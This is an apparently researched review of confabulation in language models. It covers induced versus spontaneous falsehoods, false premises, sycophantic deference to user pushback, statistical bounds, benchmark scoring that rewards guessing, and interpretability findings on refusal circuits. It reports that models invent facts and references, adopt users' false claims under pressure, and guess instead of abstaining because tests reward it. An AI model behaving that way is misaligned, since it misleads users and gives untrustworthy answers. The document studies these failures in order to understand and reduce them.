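# Induced and Spontaneous Confabulation in Language Models, and Whether They Need Different Remedies

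## What separates an induced falsehood from a spontaneous one

A language model confabulates when it states something fluent, specific and false as fact. It may name a book that nobody wrote, or put a real event in the wrong year, in the same tone it uses for true statements. Most people, including researchers, call this "hallucination". *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on whether such errors have any value, gives one reason to prefer the less familiar word: a hallucination is a false perception, and it is odd to credit a text-writing program with perceptions. A model that replies "I don't know" is abstaining, which misleads nobody, though a test may mark the reply wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error, so published rates often mix confabulations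 with abstentions.

A confabulation is spontaneous when nothing in the prompt was false or misleading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of the question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Three popular models answered it, and none gave the right title or year.

In other cases the prompt already contains the falsehood. *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to build such a case by putting the claim that watermelons will grow in your stomach before the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" A confabulation is induced if the model would not have produced it without false or pressing content in the prompt, as when a model repeats the watermelon claim only because the prompt included it.

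The two seem to need different remedies. A model that invents a dissertation title needs either the real title or training to admit that it lacks it. A model that repeats the watermelon story may already have the right answer stored, and needs training to stick to that answer. But the outputs look alike, and several researchers suspect that the same tendency causes both. If they are right, one remedy might work for both.

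### One fact, five prompts

The capital of Australia is Canberra, and a good many people would say Sydney. Here are five ways of bringing a model to that fact, or near it:

1. "What is the capital of Australia?"
2. "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?"
3. "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?"
4. The plain question again. The model answers "Canberra", and the user replies that this is wrong and that the answer is Sydney.
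5. "Which architect designed the royal palace in Canberra?" (Canberra has no royal palace.)

If a model says "Sydney" to the plain question, it has confabulated spontaneously.

The "why" question contains a false premise about which city is the capital. To answer correctly, the model has to correct that premise, although the user asked only for reasons. If it accepts the premise, it will probably supply reasons, perhaps the harbour or the city's age, and so add new fabrications to the falsehood already in the question.

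A question that includes the user's wrong belief is still a request for the truth. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" to the plain question but "Sydney" when the user's belief is included. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call this factual sycophancy: the model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject because the user appears to believe it. They use the same term for the fourth case, where the user challenges the model after it has answered correctly. Such a challenge, made without new evidence, is called pushback.

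The palace question differs from the others because no name is a correct answer. The only correct responses are that the palace does not exist or that the model has no information about such a palace.

A model fails much more often with some of these forms than with others. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran a similar series on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. They put a falsehood about each of 25 facts into five framings. When the question merely presupposed the falsehood, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model went along with it on 18 of the 25. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model did so on between one and four, even if the prompt cited an invented source or claimed that everybody agreed.

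That comparison changes two things at once. The presupposing question buries the falsehood, and it also asks about something else, a population figure, so it doesn't invite the model to correct anything. The result can't show which difference made the model do worse. It also comes from a single model of modest size. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that "the prompt contained a falsehood" is a poor description of the task the model faced.

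Pushback can be much harder for a model to withstand than a falsehood stated once. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, put small models through up to four turns of rising pressure: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B ended up adopting the false answer in 95.8% of the cases where it had first answered correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B did so in 55.4%. Few real users press that hard, so these are rates under stress. With Qwen 3.5 4B, applying the cues one after another raised the rate of false adoption by 27.3 percentage points compared with presenting the same cues all together late in the conversation.

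### "Induced" is a claim about a prompt nobody sent

A falsehood is induced if the neutral prompt would not have produced it, so nobody can tell from a single answer whether it was induced. A model that says "Sydney" to a user who favours Sydney may be deferring to that user, or it may say "Sydney" to everyone. The only way to check is to send the neutral prompt too.

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the claim is best put in probabilities. Let *p* be the neutral prompt, *c* the false or pressing content, and *f* the falsehood. The amount of inducement is then

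P(*f* | *p* with *c*) − P(*f* | *p*).

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia wrongly answers "Sydney" in 10 of 100 replies, and in 60 of 100 when the user first says they believe it is Sydney. Stating the belief raises the error rate by 50 percentage points. About 10 of the 60 wrong replies would have occurred anyway, but inspecting the replies can't show which ones.

Careful experiments include this comparison. Shapira and colleagues pair every question with a neutral version and keep only the questions whose neutral version the model answers correctly. Dutta and colleagues are stricter, requiring the model to answer both the original question and an independent paraphrase correctly before any pressure begins. Between 1.5% and 20.9% of their 1,500 questions passed, depending on the model. Without this check, most of the errors they attributed to pressure could have occurred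 because the model didn't know the answer.

A question needs to be asked more than once because a model can answer one neutral wording correctly and another wrongly. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings, none of which added information. If any version produced the right answer, they labelled the original error a "semantic illusion". They kept "confabulation" for confident errors that no version corrected, a much narrower use of the word than the one above. The labels stabilised after about ten paraphrases. Further paraphrases can only change a label from "confabulation" to "semantic illusion", because a single correct answer is enough to show that the model could answer the question.

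They distinguish, roughly, errors made despite knowledge from errors made from ignorance, and either kind can be induced or spontaneous. They borrow the name "semantic illusion" from a well-known effect in people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know that it was Noah. This error is induced, because the question has a false premise. But a model can also make a spontaneous error despite knowledge, when it misses a fact under one wording and gets it right under another, and neither wording contains a falsehood.

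A user can also induce a falsehood when the model never had the right answer. For example, a model might say "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" once the user has suggested it. Another model might say "Melbourne" when asked the plain question and "Sydney" to a user who believes it is Sydney. In this second case, the prompt changes which falsehood the model gives but not whether it gives one, so removing the false content from the prompt would leave the user just as misinformed.

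This distinction depends on judging which prompts are neutral, and neutrality is a matter of degree. *FramingQA* (2026) adds bias in three steps: a slanted wording of the question, a slanted premise before a neutral question, and both together. The slanted wording alone contains no false statement. *HACK* (2025) reports prompts that draw wrong answers from models that have the right ones stored. These prompts range from persuasive text with deliberate typing errors to ordinary requests for help, which annotators judged neutral. Other researchers have triggered confabulation with very long inputs or by assigning the model a persona, according to the survey of earlier work in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Those errors are induced in a loose sense, since a plainer prompt would have avoided them, but they fall outside the definition used above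 because nothing in the prompt is false and nobody is pressing for a particular answer.

The question "Who designed the royal palace in Canberra?" is hard to classify because removing its false premise leaves no question to compare it with. Asking whether Canberra has a royal palace is a different test, and a model could pass it yet still name an architect when asked for one. Models often fabricate answers to prompts with false premises. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 17 models, taken together, fabricated on 94% of prompts about nonexistent packages for npm, a library of JavaScript code. Whether such fabrications count as induced depends on which question one accepts as the neutral comparison.

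Even asking for the title of Kalai's dissertation puts slight pressure on a model to give a title rather than say "I don't know." Every question creates some pressure to answer, so "spontaneous" can only mean that the prompt introduced nothing false and added no pressure beyond what any question creates.

### The clinical pair of terms

Neurologists faced the same difficulty with patients. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) define clinical confabulation as statements or actions that are unintentionally at odds with a person's history and present situation. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, trace the history of the main division between types. In 1901, Bonhoeffer separated confabulations of embarrassment, which cover a gap in memory,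 from dream-like ones that arise unprompted. Berlyne called the two types "momentary" and "fantastic" in 1972, and Kopelman introduced the current terms, "provoked" and "spontaneous", in 1987.

In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) examined whether the two kinds share a cause by testing 16 patients with severe amnesia. They counted provoked confabulations as the false words a patient produced when recalling a word list. Spontaneous confabulations were harder to identify, because an examiner can never be sure of not having provoked them. They therefore classed a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on a false story. One woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because her little boy had not been fed, though her children were grown up. She produced no false words in the memory test,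 while another patient produced 37 but never confabulated in conversation.

Each kind therefore occurred without the other, a pattern that neurologists call a double dissociation. In addition, only the spontaneous confabulators had trouble telling whether a picture had appeared in the current run of a test or in one an hour earlier. But the group had only sixteen patients, and a later study found a less clear division. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) looked for four forms in 29 patients. False words in list recall were separate from the other forms, which partly overlapped, and the team concluded that a simple two-way split is too coarse.

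These findings do not carry over to language models, because the terms mean different things in the two fields. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) defines a provoked confabulation as one produced in response to a direct question. The question need not be misleading. If an amnesic patient is asked for the title of a dissertation and invents one, that is a provoked confabulation, but the same invention from a chatbot is spontaneous in the sense used for models. The clinically spontaneous case, the woman with her suitcase, has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot that only replies.

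| What happens | Clinical term | Term for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer to an ordinary question | Provoked | Spontaneous |
| A false answer that depends on false content in the question | Provoked, or a matter of suggestibility | Induced |
| A false story that nobody asked for, and that the person acts on | Spontaneous | No clear counterpart |

AI researchers use the clinical term "provoked confabulation" in two senses, so readers have to check which one applies. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses it for a person's response to an ordinary question they cannot answer. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) likens it to prompting a model with a reference to a section of text that does not exist.

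The causes do not transfer to language models either. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) attributes spontaneous confabulation to damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that normally signals when a memory has no bearing on the present. The patient studies are not evidence about language models, and nothing in them suggests that a model contains such a filter. They do suggest a way to test whether induced and spontaneous confabulation are distinct in models. Researchers can look for cases where one occurs without the other, and for a measurement that tracks only one of them.

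### How researchers look inside a model

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This produces a base model, which can continue text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it examples of good replies, then adjusting it towards replies that get high ratings from people or from a second model built to score them. Minerva-7B was pretrained on 2.48 trillion tokens, and its developers used a single scoring model in the last part of post-training.

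When the trained model runs, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. Minerva-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers, each containing attention heads and feedforward neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" can affect the answer. Feedforward neurons work on one token position at a time. Each responds to some pattern in the activations and adds to them, and many researchers think that these neurons store much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for every possible next token. Every answer passes through both attention heads and feedforward neurons, so we can't simply attribute induced errors to the former and spontaneous errors to the latter.

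Researchers in this field rely mainly on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations, such as whether a premise is true. In an intervention, researchers change the activations or the weights (the numbers set during training) and check whether the output changes. The difference matters because a probe can detect information that plays no part in producing the answer.

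Davide and Collovà's experiment shows that a direction used to detect a falsehood may not help correct it. Their probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer. They then took 25 cases in which Minerva had repeated a falsehood although the true word was still readable in its activations, and removed the direction that the probe relied on. This restored the right answer in none of the cases. Removing the direction belonging to the false word restored it in 11, and removing a random direction restored it in none. To remove a direction *v* of length one from the list of activations *h*, they replaced *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which deletes the part of *h* that points along *v*. Twenty-five cases from one model are too few to establish a general law, and in three of them the intervention made the answer worse. Still, a probe that detects both kinds of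 confabulation is weaker evidence of a common cause than an intervention that changes both.

### Three positions and what they imply for remedies

One view is that induced and spontaneous falsehoods share a mechanism called over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. An over-compliant model supplies a title when asked for one, and gives reasons when asked why Australia chose Sydney as its capital. The main source for this idea is *H-Neurons* (2025), which identified neurons associated with hallucination and increased their activity. The models then accepted more false premises, became more sycophantic and followed more harmful instructions. This evidence comes from an intervention, which counts in its favour. However, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original work never directly measured whether the same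 neurons turn up across different tasks.

If induced and spontaneous falsehoods share one mechanism, a remedy for one should also reduce the other. Training a model to abstain on plain questions beyond its knowledge should also make it more likely to reject the premise about Sydney, and training it against false premises should make it invent fewer dissertation titles. Developers could then work on whichever failure is easier to train against.

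One view is that spontaneous confabulation comes from how models learn facts, while induced confabulation comes from how they use what is in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if every training text were true. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model changes its answer because of information in the prompt. The model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. They do not claim that spontaneous errors work differently. That is an inference, though a natural one, since the question about Kalai's dissertation contains no claim for the model to give weight to.

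If the mechanisms are separate, each remedy should reduce the failure it targets and do little for the other. The side effects should also differ. Training a model to abstain may make it decline questions it could have answered, while training it to resist its users may make it reject their true corrections, a risk that Shapira and colleagues warn about.

A missing fact and a misleading prompt are different causes of falsehoods, but both may bring the model to the same point, where it should hold back and instead commits to a specific answer.

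Some remedies would then work for both kinds of falsehood. Anything that makes a model less ready to assert an answer should reduce both, while a remedy aimed at the cause of one kind should help only with that kind. Teaching the model the title of Kalai's dissertation, for example, would not keep it from naming Sydney as the capital of Australia when a user insists on it. Even the shared remedy would help more with the unknown title, where "I don't know" is the best reply the model can give, than with the capital, where "I don't know" is much worse than "Canberra", an answer the model could have given.

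This last position is easy to confuse with the one-mechanism view if a test counts only falsehoods, because on either view a single remedy can reduce both induced and spontaneous ones. To tell the two views apart, a test must also record what the model says instead of the falsehood. In one follow-up test, Dutta and colleagues took 126 conversations in which a model had just adopted a false answer and asked the question again, telling the model to disregard earlier claims. Only 20 replies endorsed the falsehood, but just 68 were correct. Another 36 abstained or hedged, and two gave some other answer.

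## How a model fabricates when nothing in the prompt is false

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a small trial with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The prompt was a request for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the model knew it. Nothing in the prompt was false, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

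There are two main explanations for errors like this. One is statistical and concerns how models are trained and graded, treating the model as a black box. The other comes from studying what happens inside models as they either answer or decline.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

A base model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even if this text contained no errors, a model fitted to it would usually still make some. The idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

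Take a finite set of plausible statements, and split it into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count it as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

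generation error rate ≥ 2 × (test error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept an error, which happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates an accepted error at least twice as often as the test contains it. The second is to reject a valid statement because the model gave it too little probability. If δ is small, the model produces low-probability statements about as often as the training text does. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/|*E*| each, or |*V*|/|*E*| in total, and the rest are errors.

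The bound can be very tight, as it is for a single birthday. If the model has no information and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each date gets 1/365, just below the 1/364 threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It is then wrong on half the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

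Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small. If δ were large, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would lower the training loss. But a system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" has a large δ and never hallucinates. For this reason, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls hallucination inevitable only for base models.

### Facts that appear once

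A base model's expected error rate depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked this rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text, and the later work extended their result to cover prompts and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

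Facts that a model has seen only once matter here because they indicate how many facts it never saw. The model may still remember a birthday it has read only once. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample have turned up only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth.

For facts with no pattern behind them, the full bound holds with 99% probability:

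error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of once-seen facts, *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates, δ at zero and 100 million examples, the bound comes to about 18%. With one million examples it falls below 8%, so the simple "at least 20%" is a statement about very large samples. For most country capitals *s* is zero and the bound gives no information, which fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong.

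Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for many abstentions in that text. A base model that imitates them will abstain about as often as the people in its training text did, and what they didn't know is a poor guide to the gaps in its own knowledge.

The scope of this result depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines truth only by the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The later version lets *E* be any set of errors, so it covers actual falsehoods, but it still assumes that the training text is free of errors.

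Kalai and colleagues note that the count of once-seen facts does not explain invented references. Authors publicise their papers, so the same reference appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Few references should be once-seen, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't violate the bound, which only sets a minimum error rate, but something else must be producing these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does. Letter counting is another such case. The model processes text as tokens rather than letters, so it miscounts letters however much text it was trained on.

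Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the cause of fabrication in how a model's parts combine their partial knowledge. He proves only that this produces excess confidence under certain conditions, and an overconfident answer can still be true.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Post-training could in principle turn these guesses into abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. On most tests a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a randomly guessed birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Of the ten popular benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave a little.

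Ranking by accuracy alone puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, even though o4-mini answered more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

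*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence, *p*, is above the chosen threshold, *t*.

At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

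To test such scoring, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave its answer only if it judged the two versions consistent. This cut errors in all four models. Under ordinary scoring it also lowered the score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt included a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

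That last result is good evidence of overconfidence, since the instructions had told the models the exact penalty for an error. The rest of the experiment shows that relying on accuracy scores would steer a developer away from a method that works. It is harder to say whether such scores cause models to guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

### How a familiar name switches off the refusal

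None of this explains why a chat model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. To find out, researchers have examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders and similar tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as the sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a direction in the activations and often responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding its direction to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting that direction.

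The most detailed picture comes from Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to mark it as a conversation, the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. Researchers traced the difference to a chain of features:

1. The format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user has asked. The default is to decline.
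2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, again by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features respond and suppress both of the other groups.
4. Features for the answer itself, here the name of a sport, can then determine the reply.

The interventions mostly supported this. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, which on some runs was chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words of doubt instead of "basketball". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work were far stronger than anything that occurs naturally. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.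 They also studied only a handful of prompts, so there are no success rates to report.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found the central part of this circuit in smaller open models and tested it on more questions. They asked the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found features that responded almost only to one group or the other, across all four types of entity. For example, one feature responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

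The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often, and strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The added direction was also large, about twice the size of the activations it was added to.

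The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. Certain attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend less even to familiar ones. So one signal seems to influence both whether the model retrieves a fact and whether it declines to answer when it has none.

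This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. On the Karpathy question, some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

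A model constantly sees the names of prominent authors in many contexts, so recognising a name is a poor guide to whether it can recall a particular title. This explains false references better than any count of facts the model saw only once in training.

### How the two accounts fit together

The statistical account explains where the guess comes from. A base model has to continue the sentence about Michael Batkin, and sentences of that kind usually end with a sport. Post-training builds the circuit that holds such guesses back, apparently out of parts that were already there. Ferrando and colleagues found their features using autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. So a base model already represents that a name is unfamiliar, although its training does little to make its output reflect this.

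If both accounts are right, questions about rare facts tied to frequently mentioned names should be the riskiest. A person may appear in thousands of documents, and their birthday in one or none. The bound applies to individual facts, but the brake responds largely to the name, so it should release on questions where the model still has to guess. Asking for the title of a much-cited computer scientist's dissertation is plausibly such a question. No one has yet tested this by comparing how often a name and a fact occur in the training text with how strongly the features respond.

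The theorem holds for any kind of model, whereas the circuit was found in a few models. Work from 2026 casts doubt on one part of the circuit account, that models decline to answer by default.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147 of them, all about a time after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions name a year, and Kazei had written many of them to elicit refusals. The model declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, and got about two thirds of them wrong. It seems to have learned to decline questions about recent dates rather than questions it can't answer. Kazei also searched for a feature that marks confabulation and found none. In this model, confabulation looks like an ordinary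 attempt to answer without the necessary fact.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found nearly the reverse of the order of events in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "unsure". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Parts of the model that promote answering acted in the earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. On average, the margin still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Amplifying the abstaining parts even a thousandfold hardly changed this.

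These results don't strictly contradict each other. Many of the unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used came with a passage that lacked the answer, and a familiar name matters little in that case. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a commercial product whose developers trained it against such guesses. Still, its tendency to decline by default seems to come from its own post-training, since the small open models are closer to answering by default.

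The studies agree that the choice to answer is partly separate from the knowledge behind the answer. When Kazei pushed Qwen3's activations away from refusal, most refusals turned into confabulations, while correct answers stayed correct. Pushing the activations towards refusal made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. The rest answered anyway. Writing in a refusal's opening words by hand, without changing the activations, worked equally well.

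### Errors that neither account covers

Both accounts mainly cover facts the model lacks, but many spontaneous errors involve facts it has. For example, a model answers some of the questions from the previous section correctly once someone rewords them.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test for a related failure. They paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fits both, and added one fact that rules one out. For instance, the description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity can lead a model to answer Einstein. Over 2,925 questions, eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered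 correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

Models make similar errors on everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 such questions, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to priors. A prompt calls up several associations, and the one that was most frequent in training can outweigh the one that the prompt supports. Their theorem assumes that the prompt itself doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their evidence is entirely behavioural. The error rates hold whether or not the theory is right, and they limit what the familiar-name circuit can explain. Einstein and Fermi are both famous, the model has the relevant facts, and it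 is right to answer. It fails afterwards, when it chooses between two answers, so a stronger tendency to decline would at best replace a wrong name with an unnecessary "I don't know".

The broader statistical result can include such errors, since it applies to any model that is poor at telling valid statements from invalid ones. The part about facts seen only once does not apply to them.

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models the correct intermediate answers, one at a time, to questions that require several facts in a row. Supplying nearly all of these answers lowered the paper's measure of confident fabrication to 0.536, statistically no different from chance, as would be expected if missing facts were the cause. But supplying only one raised the measure to 0.656. A little true information apparently made the models more likely to complete the chain with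 something invented.

### What to expect when the prompt contains a falsehood

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active both when the assistant admits ignorance and when it disputes the premise of a question. In "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?", both names are familiar, so they should suppress the features the model needs in order to object. No part of the circuit traced so far checks whether Sydney is the capital. This account therefore predicts that the model will supply reasons for the choice. It also predicts that the model will name an architect if asked who designed the royal palace in Canberra, because Canberra is well known even though the palace doesn't exist.

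Models nearly always fabricated when asked about the nonexistent npm packages in *Refusing the Impossible*, even though a premise built around an invented name should be less likely to cause fabrication, since the model has nothing to recognise. Invented package names often consist of ordinary programming words, which might make them seem familiar. It is also possible that these models lack a strong default towards declining.

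The statistical account predicts more errors too, for a different reason. Its bounds assume that the prompts a model receives resemble those it was trained on. Questions that take a falsehood for granted are probably uncommon in ordinary text, and replies that correct them may be rarer still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists unusual prompts of this general kind as a source of error beyond the minimum set by the theorem.

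Neither account helps much to explain what happens when a user says, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" The model has the correct capital stored and should answer, so the mechanism that stops it from answering when it lacks the knowledge isn't needed here. Whether it says "Sydney" or "Canberra" depends on how much weight the user's opinion carries against the stored fact.

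## How a false premise in a question produces a fabricated answer

A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital may still invent reasons when asked why Australia chose Sydney as its capital. To avoid this, the model has to detect that the second question contains a claim about which city is the capital and check that claim against its stored knowledge. The result of the check then has to override the request for an explanation, so that the model corrects the user instead of supplying reasons.

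Each step can fail on its own. The model may treat the premise as background and never check it. The check can fail because the model never learned the capital, or because it learned the capital but doesn't retrieve it under this wording. Or the model's activations may represent the conflict between Sydney and Canberra, but the reply gives reasons anyway. The error comes from ignorance only if the model never learned the capital. In the other cases, it would have named the capital correctly if asked directly, so training it on more geography would not help.

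These steps describe the task. Nobody has shown that a model works through them in that order, or that they are separate inside the model. The division is still useful because different experiments on false premises concern different steps.

### A few attention heads at the false word

*Whispers that Shake Foundations*, published early in 2024, was the first detailed look inside a model at this failure. To rule out ignorance as the cause, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) used only facts about films and prizes that Meta's Llama 2 chat models gave correctly when asked directly. They then changed one element of each fact and built a question on the result, such as why Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1920, when the correct year is 1921. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the true fact in only 24.3% of its replies to the film questions and 4.8% of its replies to the prize questions. The 7-billion-parameter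 model gave it in 46.5% and 14.4%, respectively.

The wording of the question greatly affected the results. On the film questions, the 7B model gave the true fact 78.9% of the time with one template and 24.1% with another. For the 13B model, the range was 52.1% to 0.8%. The scoring is also rough, since a reply passed if the true fact appeared anywhere in it. A reply that said Einstein won nothing in 1920 but didn't give the right year would have failed.

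To find out which parts of the model were responsible, Yuan and colleagues followed each false-premise question with a sentence asking the model to fill in the true fact. They ran this prompt once with the false word and once with a meaningless "XX" in its place. Then they repeated the first run, replacing a single attention head's output with its output from the "XX" run and freezing all the other heads. If the model's score for the true fact rose, that head had been passing on harmful information from the false word. A handful of heads, mostly in the first half of the layers, had far more effect than the rest.

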